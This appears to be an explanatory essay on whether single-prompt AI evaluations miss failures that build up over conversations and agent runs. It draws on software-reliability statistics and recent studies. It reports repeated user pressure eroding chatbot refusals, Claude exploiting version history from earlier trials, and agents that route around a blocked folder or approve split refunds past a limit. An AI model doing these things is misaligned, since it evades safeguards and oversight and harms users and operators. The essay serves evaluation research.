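# Do AI evaluations built from independent prompts miss failures that develop over many steps?

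## How AI systems are scored on sets of prompts

An AI evaluation is a test in which someone gives an AI system an input and grades the output. One common form tests a language model (a program that generates text in response to text, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude) on a long list of separate questions or requests, called prompts. In a single-prompt suite, the evaluator draws the prompts independently, starts the model afresh for each one, grades one response to each, and reports the share of responses that pass.

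People mostly use AI systems for more than a single prompt, such as conversations of twenty or thirty messages or jobs that take hundreds of actions. A model might handle the opening requests well and still go wrong at the fifteenth message because of something in the previous fourteen. Researchers disagree about how often this happens and how much of it single-prompt tests miss, and the answer affects how much anyone should trust a published score.

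### What a model receives at each step

At each step, a language model receives a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and generates more. The sequence it receives is the context, which Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines as the set of tokens included when sampling from the model. The context typically holds the developer's standing instructions, the user's messages, the model's earlier replies and any documents the software has added. Its size is limited by the context window, which OpenAI's *Conversation state* describes as the maximum number of tokens in a single request, including output.

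The model keeps nothing between requests. According to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for programmers who build on the company's Claude models, the programmer normally sends the whole conversation again every time. In the guide's example, a request containing a two-word greeting has 12 input tokens. The next request, which contains the greeting, Claude's reply and a new question, has 30. The programmer can also write earlier replies by hand and present them as the model's. Anthropic and OpenAI can both store a conversation on their own servers (Anthropic's version is still in beta), but OpenAI still counts and bills the earlier turns as input. So a conversation is mechanically a series of growing prompts, and an evaluator could in principle use the entire context of turn 15 as a single test prompt.

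A turn is one response by the model in a conversation. A step is more general and can be either one response or one action. Models act through tool calls, which are structured requests to do something such as search a database or edit a file. The surrounding software carries out the request and adds the result to the context for the next step. An agent is a model that repeats this cycle with little or no human help. Anthropic's short definition of agents is "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop" (an LLM is a large language model).

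Long jobs overflow the context window, so developers give agents stored memory by having them write notes to a file and read them back later. Developers also use compaction, in which the model summarises a nearly full context and continues from the summary. Anthropic describes a Claude agent playing Pokémon that kept tallies over thousands of game steps and used its own notes to resume multi-hour training sequences after its context was reset. Earlier steps can therefore still affect an agent whose context has been cleared. Actions such as deleting a file or issuing a refund also change the conditions for the agent's next step, whatever its context contains.

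A trajectory is the sequence of inputs, responses and actions from the start of a run to its end. The history at a given step is everything earlier in the trajectory that can affect that step, including text, stored memory and changes to files or systems.

### From prompts to a percentage

According to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a single-turn evaluation consists of a prompt, a response and grading logic. The prompts might be exam questions, requests from real users or cases that experts wrote for the evaluation. The model receives each prompt in a fresh context, without the earlier prompts or its responses to them.

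The grader can be code, another language model or a person. Code can check for an exact match or run a program's tests. It is fast and cheap, but it rejects valid answers in an unexpected form. A model with a written rubric handles free-form answers better, but its judgements vary from run to run and need calibration against human ones. Expert human judgements are the reference standard, but they are slow and expensive to collect. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI institutes, recommends checking any automated grader against human judgements on a representative sample.

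Suppose now that 980 of 1,000 responses are acceptable. The score is 98%. A different thousand prompts would have given a slightly different score, and the error bar is an estimate of how different. When every response is simply a pass or a fail, the standard error of a proportion p over n independent prompts is

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.98 × 0.02 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0044.

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side. That makes about 0.9 percentage points, so the interval runs from 97.1% to 98.9%.

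The interval's meaning depends on what the evaluator wants to know. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from NIST, the US standards agency, separates benchmark accuracy (performance on exactly these thousand questions) from generalized accuracy (performance across the wider universe of similar questions). The simple formula gives a valid interval for generalized accuracy and an unnecessarily wide one for benchmark accuracy. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) states the underlying assumption that the questions are random draws from an infinite, unseen population. Sometimes the questions aren't separate draws, as when several concern the same passage of text. On two popular evaluations, the standard error that allows for such grouping reached three times the naive one or more. In the example, a factor of three would widen 0.9 points to about 2.6.

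All of this concerns chance variation in which prompts are drawn from a population, and drawing more prompts doesn't help if the population is the wrong one. Using 100,000 opening messages instead of 1,000 shrinks the interval to less than 0.1 points either way, but the suite still contains only opening messages.

Running each prompt several times doesn't reveal failures that develop over many steps either, though it does show how reliable an AI system is. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds in 75% of trials. It has only about a 42% chance of passing three trials out of three, which matters if customers expect the product to work every time. But each trial starts the task from scratch, so the first can't affect the third the way an early step in a conversation can affect a later one.

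### What the percentage is a percentage of

Software engineers faced a version of this problem long before language models. In *Guidelines for Statistical Testing*, written for the European Space Agency, Strigini and Littlewood (1997) explain how to estimate a program's reliability by testing it. The tester needs an operational profile, which gives the probabilities of different inputs, and sequences of inputs, in real use. The failure rate in testing estimates the failure rate in operation only if the test cases occur with those same probabilities.

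The tester also has to decide what counts as one trial. Strigini and Littlewood call this a test run, a stretch of operation that can sensibly be judged correct or incorrect. It can be as short as the response to a single command or as long as a whole mission. Flight control software reads its sensors repeatedly, and each reading is strongly correlated with the one before, so they often want the tester to treat the whole trajectory, or a long stretch of it, as one input. A program that reads two variables a hundred times then has an input with 200 dimensions, and the operational profile has to assign probabilities over all of them. They also allow a test run to begin partway through, with the program's internal state set by hand to imitate earlier use.

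In the example of the thousand prompts, each test run is one response from an empty context, so the 98% estimates the chance that a first response to prompts like these is acceptable. Suppose the evaluator had instead drawn 1,000 whole conversations, marked each one as a pass or a fail, and arranged a full reset between them (a renewal point, after which behaviour no longer depends on what came before). If 980 had passed, the result would still be 98% plus or minus 0.9 points, but it would estimate the chance that a whole conversation passes. The draws are equally independent in both cases, and only the length of the test run differs. Complaints about "independent tests" that don't separate independence from length usually blame independence when the problem is length.

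Users mostly want to know how an AI system performs over a whole task or conversation. Someone who asks a customer-service agent for a refund wants the right amount in the right account, and an acceptable first message is not much comfort if the fourth one goes wrong. NIST's risk framework similarly defines reliability as the ability to perform as required "without failure, for a given time interval", under given conditions. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) cites that definition in arguing that accuracy alone is not enough to characterise an AI system. A single-prompt score covers an interval of only one response. Using it to predict whether a twenty-turn conversation will be free of failures requires an assumption about how later turns relate to earlier ones.

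Regulators have begun to ask for tests that more closely match real use. The safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers to show external validity, meaning that results under test conditions carry over to real ones. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to approximate real use in prompt format, interaction style and task complexity, as far as is practical. However, its guide excludes tests of agents and of long tasks, and refers readers elsewhere for the extra difficulties they raise. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes automated benchmarks as a common instrument that "cannot meet all AI evaluation objectives". The institutes that publish guidance on these scores therefore don't claim that the scores cover everything. The greater risk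 is that a buyer or an official mistakes a score of 98% for the reliability of the product.

### The claim as premises

The case against relying on single-prompt suites can be set out in three premises and a conclusion.

1. Deployed AI systems carry history from one step to the next.
2. The probability of failure at a step depends on that history.
3. Single-prompt suites contain little history or none.
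4. So some failures go unseen in these suites, and anyone who reads the score as the reliability of whole conversations or tasks will misjudge it.

Few people dispute that deployed systems carry history, since chat products and agents feed earlier steps back into the model. One exception is a program that sorts incoming emails into folders, one email per request. It starts from scratch every time, so a single-prompt suite is the right length for testing it. Suites of independent prompts contain little history, almost by definition. An evaluator can paste an old conversation into a prompt, as described above, but that makes it a recorded-history test, which gives the model an existing partial trajectory and grades what comes next.

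The main disagreement is over how strongly failures depend on what came earlier, and why. *FIGS* (2026), a test of sycophancy (the tendency to tell users what they want to hear), uses conversations with five replies. Only 6% of the failures its judge cited were in the first reply, compared with the 20% expected if failures were spread evenly. This is strong evidence that first replies don't represent later ones, but weaker evidence about ordinary use, because the pressure and flattery in these conversations build up over the five user messages.

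*TurnFlow* (2026) took cases that a model consistently failed in conversation and put all the same facts and constraints, with the final question, into one prompt. The model could then solve a substantial proportion of them, and it still solved most of the cases it had consistently passed in conversation. If the failed tasks had been too hard for the model, putting everything in one prompt should not have made so many of them solvable, so how the conversation unfolded seems responsible for a good part of the failures.

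In *DistressBench* (2026), which tests how models support people in crisis, the average score was 0.685 on 419 multi-turn tasks and 0.742 on 299 single-turn tasks. The researchers concluded that they could not attribute this gap to degradation over turns, because the two sets contain different tasks and the multi-turn ones may be harder or have stricter rubrics. They had tried to measure degradation directly by asking clinicians to grade every turn, but withdrew the attempt because the clinicians agreed barely more than they would by chance (a kappa of about 0.03, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

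Earlier steps can also make failure less likely. A user's correction or an agent's own notes may help the system succeed at a step it would have failed without them, so a single-prompt score could in principle underestimate the system's reliability.

Even if all three premises hold, the cheaper single-prompt test might still stand in for the conversation test if models that do well on one also do well on the other. *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (2026) partly supports this, with a rank correlation of 0.732 between models' scores on single requests and on conversations. But some models changed rank considerably. GLM-4-32B was sixth on single requests and first in conversation, while DeepSeek-V2-Lite fell from third to eighth. A rank correlation also doesn't show how often models fail, because every model could get much worse over a conversation while the order stayed the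 same. *TurnWise* (2026) goes further and concludes that multi-turn ability is a distinct ability that single-turn evaluation does not capture.

An outline for an Anthropic webinar makes the stronger claim that single-turn evaluations "miss most of what goes wrong in an AI agent", but it is promotional copy and gives no measurement. The weaker claim, that such evaluations miss some failures, needs only documented cases. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives at least suggestive evidence for it, describing failures that the company's existing evaluations had not captured. Showing that single-turn evaluations miss most failures would require counting the failures in real use and working out how many a first-response test would have caught. *FIGS* reports a count of roughly that kind, but from test conversations about one type of failure.

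## What independence means in a test

The word "independent" can describe three properties of a test. An evaluator draws cases independently if the choice of one doesn't affect the choice of the next. Outcomes are independent if learning that one run failed doesn't change the probability that the next one will fail. And a run starts from a reset if nothing left over from earlier runs can affect it. The evaluator controls how cases are drawn and whether runs are reset, but independence of outcomes is a property of the results that the evaluator can't simply choose.

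Strigini and Littlewood write independence of outcomes as

P(run i fails | run i − 1 failed) = P(run i fails).

In ordinary software, they argue, a failure tends to be more likely right after another failure, because whatever caused the first is often still there. The program's internal state may be corrupt, the computer may be overloaded, or the inputs may have moved into a range that the programmers handled badly. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) uses a model with two probabilities, the overall probability of failure x and the probability λ that a failure is followed by another. Outcomes are independent when λ equals x, and failures cluster when λ is larger.

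### Each property without the others

Suppose a tester draws commands at random and sends them to a program that runs all day. One command corrupts a table in the program's memory, and the program then mishandles the next forty commands, whatever they are. The draws were independent, but the outcomes depended on each other because the tester didn't reset the program between commands.

A language model can be tested in the same way. In *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025) gave a model 300 questions from one benchmark in a single session, sending the whole conversation with each question. After 299 questions, the model was receiving about 201 kilobytes of earlier material. They didn't report how much this changed its answers. They compared an accuracy of 91.5%, which represented independence,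 with assumed accuracies of 94.0% and 94.5%, and calculated how much the difference would change their overall reliability estimate. The experiment shows how quickly history builds up when the model isn't reset, but it is weak evidence about the effect of that history.

A test can also have resets without the other two properties. In a reading test with several questions on each passage, the evaluator can ask each question in a fresh context. The questions still come in groups, and a model that misreads a difficult passage will probably miss several of them. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) represents this by giving each group its own success rate, which varies around the overall rate. The more these rates vary, the more strongly the results within a group are correlated. With the correction in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, five questions that always have the same result count as one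 observation, and five with uncorrelated results count as five.

Outcomes can be independent even when the cases aren't drawn at random and the system isn't reset between them. For example, a service might lose 1% of requests at random because of a faulty network link. If a tester works through an alphabetical list of requests in one session without restarting anything, the failures are still independent, because neither a request nor the ones before it affect whether the link drops it.

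Even random draws and careful resets don't guarantee independent outcomes. Anthropic warns that if several trials fail because the test machine has too little memory, those trials aren't independent. In a separate experiment on 227 coding problems, with ten attempts at each, scores rose steadily, but by only 1.54 percentage points, as Anthropic increased the machines' memory to five times the baseline. The memory limit is just one of the test's conditions if every customer will run the product on the same kind of machine, but if customers' machines vary, even a thousand trials on one machine test only one memory limit.

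### Choosing the test run

An evaluator could try to make outcomes independent by removing every link between runs, clearing all internal variables and choosing each input without regard to the last. Strigini and Littlewood see a conflict between this and the need for a test's inputs and internal states to be like those that arise in use. In use, they arise along trajectories, with each step growing out of earlier ones, so removing every link makes the test less like the use it is meant to predict.

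Their rule is to choose a test run long enough that successive stretches of that length are independent in real operation. If the tester then runs the software under the same conditions, the test outcomes will be independent too. For a spacecraft whose operations during a mission are strongly correlated, the run should be the whole mission, or one phase if the phases are independent. In *MCPA*, a paper on estimating properties of programs from samples of their executions, Böhme (2019) also wants independent units of behaviour with a beginning and an end, such as a user's session from login to logout. If the result of one execution can depend on previous ones, he suggests treating each as a step within a single longer execution.

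It matters that the rule starts from use, because resetting a model after every prompt removes one source of dependence between outcomes in the test, however strongly the steps depend on each other in the product. Son, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Inference*, ran into this kind of dependence when they tried to measure the benefit of memory. Their system stores its reasoning on each question and retrieves it when a similar question comes up. When they reran the same questions without clearing the store, the system retrieved its own earlier answers. In one such run, all 100 questions already had a stored trace. On one dataset, scores rose with run order in all six groups, and removing the contamination lowered a score from 0.295 to 0.228.

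Son and colleagues had to clear the memory store between conditions to make the comparison fair. But each benchmark question came with its own evidence and was unrelated to the others, which left the memory with almost nothing useful to retrieve. The system could retrieve something for only 24% of questions. Across eight pairs of runs, with 100 questions in each run, switching the memory on changed accuracy by +0.015, with a 95% interval from −0.011 to +0.046. Son and colleagues describe the accuracy benefit of memory as untested, not disproved, which seems right because the resets and the unrelated questions together kept the test from exercising what it was supposed to measure.

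Evaluators sometimes deliberately limit how much history an agent sees. *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores* (2026) studies how agents in a group discussion respond to the stated identities of their peers. Each agent sees only the previous round and isn't told which response was its own. This keeps effects from compounding over the rounds, so a difference in behaviour is easier to trace to the identities. The design suits that question, but the results can't show how much any bias would grow in agents that remember the whole discussion.

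### Renewal points and the telephone switch

A long run can still yield many separate trials if it contains renewal points, after each of which the system's behaviour follows the same probabilities. Resetting the software is one way to create a renewal point, but Strigini and Littlewood add that the inputs after the reset must also be independent of the inputs before it. Suppose a user gets a bad answer from a chatbot, opens a new chat and asks again. The model no longer has the earlier conversation, but the user has brought back the same problem. A second failure is therefore more likely than it would be for a randomly chosen user, even though the model was fully reset.

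Their main example is a telephone switch, the equipment that connects calls. The natural choice for a trial is a single call, but calls affect each other. Each one changes the switch's records of busy lines and bills. An event in a town can set off a rush of calls there. One call may also lead to another, as when someone hangs up and phones a third person. Switches in different regions also face different traffic. Strictly, the tester would need to treat a long period of traffic as one run, and sample many such periods from all the places where switches will operate.

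Testers avoid most of this work by making four assumptions:

- The details of one call, such as the number dialled, have little effect on whether the next call fails.
- Any effects that a call does have are mostly short-lived, so two calls far apart in time are practically independent.
- A separate operational profile with more calls to one town is an adequate model of a rush, because those calls are otherwise ordinary.
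- Local differences such as the area code don't affect failures, so a few profiles can stand for many locations.

The tester can then leave the switch running and count calls as separate trials. This hardly changes the total operating time needed to support a given reliability claim. It mainly saves the work of repeatedly setting up a realistic internal state, which is considerable because a working switch holds so much information about lines, calls and bills.

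Strigini and Littlewood stress that these are assumptions about how the switch behaves, and that testers often make them without noticing. Testers can check some of them by experiment and others by reading the design, for instance to confirm that the switch overwrites a call's data when the call ends. Even the assumption about area codes might be wrong, since a switch could behave differently with two-digit codes than with three-digit ones.

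Counting each turn of a conversation as a separate trial would need similar assumptions, which are much less plausible there. The details of earlier turns stay in the model's context until the software removes them, so there is no general reason to expect their effects to fade after a few turns. Reading the design also helps less, because an engineer can see exactly what text the software passes to the model but can't tell from the model's parameters how that text will change the reply. The assumptions are far more plausible for conversations with different users of a chatbot that keeps no memory between conversations.

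### Four kinds of AI system

For a chatbot that starts each conversation with an empty context, the test run should usually be one conversation. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues similarly define reliability as the probability of completing the next n tasks without a failure, where a task can be a series of related prompts with a single goal. They assume that tasks succeed or fail independently, because users can open a new chat for each one. If the probability of success on a task is θ, the reliability over n tasks is θⁿ. They don't apply the formula to individual prompts within a task, because those often depend on each other. In their experiments, however, the tasks are benchmark questions and coding problems, so each task is only one response long.

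When a chatbot keeps memory across sessions, a new chat is no longer a renewal point. If the chatbot stores the wrong address in January, it can send a parcel to the wrong place in March. The test run then has to cover all the sessions that share the memory, which might mean every session on an account. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) uses a shorter version, in which the natural test run is a group of four to six sessions involving the same people or things. In one session, the simulated user mentions a fact and tells the agent not to act on it yet. The fact may be revised in a later session, and in another the agent has to use it without being told again.

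Grading the sessions separately in that test was difficult because some agents processed a refund during the session in which the user had told them to wait. A later session meant to test their memory of the refund then appeared to succeed, because the money had already gone out. The researchers fixed this by counting a success only if the required change happened during the session being graded. Among 9,940 sessions, 22 of the memory tests began with the required change already made, and all 22 now count as failures.

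Running tasks one after another doesn't make a good memory test either. *MemoryArena* (2026) contrasts a benchmark that runs independent tasks in sequence with its own tasks, whose later parts depend on information from earlier sessions. Running independent tasks in sequence makes the run longer but adds few dependencies that require memory. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, describes work in which Orogat and Mansour use the whole sequence of a memory's states to judge whether it is correct. They prove that a system that checks only individual records can't meet all six of their conditions for correctness.

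For an agent that works for days, a run is the whole job. *SEA-Eval* (2026) claims that current agents reset their cognitive state at every task boundary. If so, the end of a job is a renewal point as long as nothing else carries over, but files, databases and sent emails usually do. Testers therefore need to restore the agent's surroundings as well as reset the agent. In some of its own tests, Anthropic found that Claude had gained an unfair advantage by reading the version history from previous trials. Compaction partway through the job isn't a renewal point either, because the summary carries earlier mistakes forward.

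Jobs of that length are expensive to repeat. Strigini and Littlewood suggest dividing a long mission into phases, if the tester can sample the phases independently and combine the results into a prediction for the whole. A software project is harder to divide. If an agent designs a program on Monday and writes it on Tuesday, a test of Tuesday's work that starts from a flawless design will miss the failures caused by Monday's mistakes. Running a few complete jobs avoids this problem, but some jobs may have a much higher failure rate than others for reasons nobody has identified, and a handful of long runs might by chance include only easy ones.

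Some agents, such as one that monitors a company's servers, have no natural stopping point. For software that runs continuously, Strigini and Littlewood suggest estimating a failure rate and, if failures arrive in bursts, counting each burst as one event. The right measure depends on the damage a failure does. If a spacecraft loses one photograph each time its program fails, the average failure rate gives the expected loss. If the first failure destroys the craft, the relevant measure is the time until the first burst. If the craft can survive a short burst, testers need to estimate how often bursts occur and how long they last.

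The hardest case is agents that share files. *GroundEval* (2026) notes that agents increasingly work with long-running memory, company systems and several users at once. In one of its examples, a coding agent answers a question about a program from a draft that was never merged into the main version. When other agents are writing such drafts, one agent's answer can depend on what another did earlier.

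By the 1997 rule, two agents aren't separate runs if one can change what the other reads. A hundred agents working in one shared repository for a day produce a hundred results but only one test run. To get a hundred independent runs, the evaluator would need a hundred copies of the repository, each with its own full team of agents. If the agents work in teams that share nothing with each other, each team can count as a run. Ordinary software has the same problem on a smaller scale. Strigini and Littlewood mention programs on one computer that make each other fail by overwriting memory or taking up processor time.

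### Two systems with the same score

More single prompts can't make up for a test run that is too short. Suppose that system A fails 1% of the time at every step. System B also fails 1% of the time for the first ten steps, but 5% of the time after that. The probability that a 50-step run of A is free of failure is

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605.

For B it is

0.99¹⁰ × 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 0.116.

| Steps in the run | A's runs free of failure | B's runs free of failure |
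| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| 10 | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| 20 | 81.8% | 54.1% |
| 30 | 74.0% | 32.4% |
| 50 | 60.5% | 11.6% |

A single-prompt suite tests only the first step, where the two systems are equally likely to fail. Any set of results is as probable from A as from B, so no statistical method can tell the systems apart. With a million prompts, each system would be expected to score 99%, give or take 0.02 percentage points. Testing whole conversations doesn't help if they stop at the tenth step, because the systems don't differ until the eleventh.

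Failures don't cluster in either system. If B fails at step 12, its probability of failing at step 13 is still 5%, the same as after a success. Although the outcomes within a run are statistically independent, a single-prompt score is misleading because later steps are more likely to fail than the first.

Longer runs would show the difference between A and B without requiring more responses. Twenty independent runs of 50 steps contain 1,000 responses, the same number as a suite of 1,000 prompts. On average, about 12 of A's runs and about two of B's would have no failures.

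The example shows that such a gap is possible, not that real systems have one. A test score can also make a system look less reliable over long runs than it is. If a third system had a 1% chance of failing at each of the first ten steps and a 0.1% chance at each later step, about 87% of its 50-step runs would be free of failure. Someone who assumed a constant failure rate based on its 99% score would predict only about 60%.

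### Whether a long prompt already contains the history

A defender of single-prompt suites can reply that the full context at step 15 of a conversation can serve as one prompt, and that for a plain chatbot this context contains everything about the conversation that can affect the next reply. System B would score about 95% on a suite whose prompts each include at least ten earlier steps, which would reveal the problem.

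Software testers have long accepted this sort of test. Strigini and Littlewood count the preset internal state as part of the input when a run starts partway through. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues note that an "input" can mean the whole sequence of inputs since the system last restarted.

An evaluator can draw long prompts independently, run each in a fresh context, grade only one response to each, and still detect failures that depend on history. The usual suite misses these failures because its prompts contain so little history.

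A collection of long prompts may not be able to replace a test of whole runs. A score at step 15 gives no information about step 30, and it isn't the probability of getting through the first 15 steps. To calculate that probability, the evaluator needs the hazard at each step (the probability of failing there, given no earlier failure) and has to multiply the chances of surviving each one. For an agent, the evaluator also has to reproduce changes outside the context, such as the deletion of a file at step 8.

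The histories also have to occur with the right frequencies, and choosing their parts separately won't achieve this. Strigini and Littlewood give the example of a hospital program for which 45% of patients are male and 10% are pregnant. A tester who treats those two facts as independent will make 4.5% of the test patients pregnant men. An evaluator who assembles a conversation from individually realistic messages can make the same kind of mistake, for example by having a customer thank the chatbot for a refund it refused two turns earlier.

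The model's own earlier replies matter as much as the user's messages. If system B becomes unreliable because of small errors in its first ten replies, prompts containing ten perfect replies written by someone else may not trigger the problem. For the telephone switch, Strigini and Littlewood suggest that running it under load for a while may be the best way to reach a realistic internal state. The same is probably true of a chatbot, in which case the evaluator has to run whole conversations to get realistic long prompts.

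## Failures that depend on earlier steps

Whether a single prompt could reveal a failure depends on how an earlier step caused it. Sometimes the evaluator only needs to paste the right history into the prompt. In other cases, the evaluator also has to recreate a damaged file or grade the whole run instead of one response.

### Errors carried forward

Suppose an agent preparing a household budget misreads a rent of £1,450 as £1,540. Every later total that includes the rent will be wrong, even if the agent does the rest of the arithmetic perfectly. A single-prompt test of document reading might catch the original mistake, but it wouldn't show how much of the later work the mistake affects.

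An early error can also make new errors more likely. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) used an easy task to separate this effect from errors that are simply carried forward. They gave models a dictionary of five-letter words, each paired with a number from −99 to 99. At each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. A turn counted as correct if the model updated its previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong. Accuracy per turn still fell as the runs went on. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one error in more than half of its runs.

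To find out why, the researchers rewrote the history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers were wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. The more errors the history contained, the worse the models did. Larger models had the same problem, but Qwen3 models that reasoned in writing before each answer (often called thinking mode) did not, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

Reasoning doesn't always help this much. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) put one or two wrong solutions to a problem into the prompt and told reasoning models to check them before writing their own. On 13 problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, one wrong solution cut the accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model, from 52% to 19%. GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 87.5% to about 82%. In another experiment, models still did worse on most tests even when they were told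 in the prompt that the solution was wrong.

The difference between the two studies may come from the tasks. Each turn of the running-total task needs a new lookup, and Sinha and colleagues noticed that the reasoning models didn't refer back to their earlier answers. In Cheng and colleagues' study, the models had to read a wrong solution to the same problem they were solving.

Cheng and colleagues graded one response to one prompt, so a single prompt can show this kind of failure if it contains the earlier mistake. The format of the pasted history also matters. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) presented the same harmful answers either as demonstrations or as documents, then asked separate questions. About 31% of the later answers were misaligned after the demonstrations, and under 1% after the documents. An evaluator who pastes in an old conversation as a quoted document might miss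 a failure that the same text would cause if it appeared as the model's own earlier turns.

### Instructions in a growing context

A bank tells its chatbot not to discuss an account until the customer has passed an identity check. The chatbot obeys at turn 2. By turn 60, thousands of words of conversation have followed the rule, and the chatbot gives out a balance without checking. If the length of the conversation caused the failure, an evaluator could reproduce it with one long prompt full of harmless conversation, but not with a short one.

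Evidence is mixed on whether length alone lowers accuracy. When Sinha and colleagues gave models a history without errors, accuracy was still lower at turn 100 than at turn 1, but models with more than 200 billion parameters remained close to perfect at turn 100. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 62.2% of programming problems with no extra text and 63.2% when about 32,000 tokens of unrelated code preceded them.

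But unlike a standing rule, a self-contained programming problem doesn't require the model to use anything from far back in its context. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) suggests that this difference matters. Inserting blocks of text into long runs did far more harm to the model's tracking of a counter that it had to update at every step than to its processing of the current item. None of these experiments directly tested a rule like the bank's, so they don't show whether, or how quickly, such rules lose force.

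### Repeated pressure

A user asks a chatbot for medical advice that it should leave to a doctor, and the chatbot refuses. The user asks again, claims to be a nurse, and then asks only for a rough idea. The chatbot concedes slightly more in each reply, until it has given the advice it first refused.

*Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (Salmani and Lewis, 2026) tested three open-weight models on two harmful requests. A second copy of each model played a user who never gave up. The share of safe replies fell from 85–100% at the first reply to 38–61% at the sixth and 15–44% at the fifty-first. Each rate covers only replies at that point in the conversation, so the decline is not merely due to longer conversations having more chances to fail.

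Salmani and Lewis found that the assistant's replies grew less safe over the conversation, while the share of user messages that their classifier labelled safe generally rose. They take this as a sign that the conversation history matters, and not only changes in how harmful the user's messages are. But they warn that a user can still pursue a harmful aim through messages labelled safe. For example, "and for someone lighter?" seems harmless alone but can be dangerous at turn 30. Their results also depend on one automated classifier, without human checks.

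A single prompt containing only that last message would not reveal the failure. A prompt containing the whole conversation could, if the model being tested had made the concessions in it. *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction* similarly attributes many multi-turn failures to how the dialogue develops rather than to any one prompt. Longer conversations do not necessarily weaken every safeguard. In *APort Vault* (2026), a test of agents that make payments, almost all the extra failures in multi-turn trials came from one category of attack.

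### Harm in the total

An agent is allowed to approve refunds of up to £50 without asking a manager. A customer who wants £400 makes eight requests for £50, and the agent approves them all. Each approval is within the limit, but together they give the customer a £400 refund that should have needed a manager's approval.

A grader who checks each approval only against the £50 limit will pass all eight, however much history the prompt contains. The evaluator has to add the total to the grading criteria. They can then use a single prompt recording the first seven approvals to test whether the agent stops before approving the eighth.

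*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) cites a 1995 model of a related problem in software engineering. In that model, by Bondavalli and colleagues, individual failures are benign but their effects accumulate. The refund case is harder to detect because a log of individual failures would be empty.

### Damaged files and memory

An agent tidying a customer list swaps the day and month in some dates of birth. Hours later, it uses the list to decide which customers are old enough to buy a product. By then it may have cleared its context, but the file still contains the wrong dates.

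A test for this failure has to start with the damaged file. One response may then be enough to show whether the agent relies on the bad dates or notices that some of them give the month as 27. Most evaluators would supply an undamaged file, which can't show either behavior.

### Which causes carry over from ordinary software

Strigini and Littlewood list corrupted internal state as one cause of clustered failures, and it applies almost unchanged to language models. They add that a first failure may have corrupted the state, or may be a sign that it was already corrupted. Similarly, an agent's first visible mistake can come long after the step that caused it.

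A corrupted context is easier to repair than most corrupted program memory, because it is text. Sinha and colleagues reduced the effect of past errors in models without thinking mode by removing the earlier turns. Removing turns doesn't repair a damaged file, however, and it also deletes anything in those turns that the model still needs.

Overload applies less well to AI models. A busy computer mainly delays or drops a model's replies, although it can also make an agent's tools fail, as happened on Anthropic's test machines that had too little memory. The experiments with error-free histories and unrelated code give only weak support for comparing a nearly full context window to an overloaded computer.

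The remaining cause involves failure regions, which are sets of inputs that make a program fail. The inputs to a control program usually change gradually, so once they enter such a region they tend to stay there for several readings. Salako and Zhao mention an autonomous vehicle that makes a series of mistakes after driving conditions suddenly change. Conversations can stay in a failure region too. Someone who writes in a language that a model handles badly will probably ask the next ten questions in the same language.

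The failures in that conversation would cluster even if no reply affected the next, so a cluster of failures in a transcript doesn't prove that the earlier ones caused the later ones. Sinha and colleagues could make the causal claim because they kept the task the same and changed only the errors in the history. If replies don't affect each other, the model would fail each question just as often in a fresh context, and a single-prompt suite with enough questions in that language can measure the failure rate. It can't show how long people keep using that language, or whether bad answers make them use it longer by forcing them to rephrase.

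### Two meanings of persistence

"Persistent" can describe a failure that continues once it has begun. Strigini and Littlewood give the example of a control program that runs in repeated cycles and, after failing in one cycle, is very likely to fail in the following cycles too. A chatbot fails persistently in this sense if it gets the date of a meeting wrong and repeats the wrong date for the rest of the conversation.

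The word can also describe an agent that keeps trying after something has blocked it. An agent without permission to open a folder might look for a backup copy, and then ask another program for the contents. Nothing has necessarily failed at the first step, since the block worked as intended. The two meanings are easy to confuse in accounts of long autonomous runs, such as OpenAI's. They call for different tests, because the evaluator needs to know how long a lasting failure continues and what ends it, but how many more attempts a blocked agent makes and how those attempts change.

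An opening prompt can't show how an agent responds to being blocked, because the block comes after the agent's first action. A prompt that includes the block can show the agent's next action, but not whether the agent would still be trying an hour later.

Both kinds of persistence can occur together. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) found that agents based on small language models tend to repeat a tool call that has just failed, and attributes this to the failed call remaining in the context. Larger models can do something similar. Gu and colleagues report that Gemini 2.5 Pro submitted the same program on its fifth, seventh and eighth attempts at one problem, although it kept receiving an error message. *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning* (2025) explains such repetition by single-turn training, which narrows the range of a model's answers.

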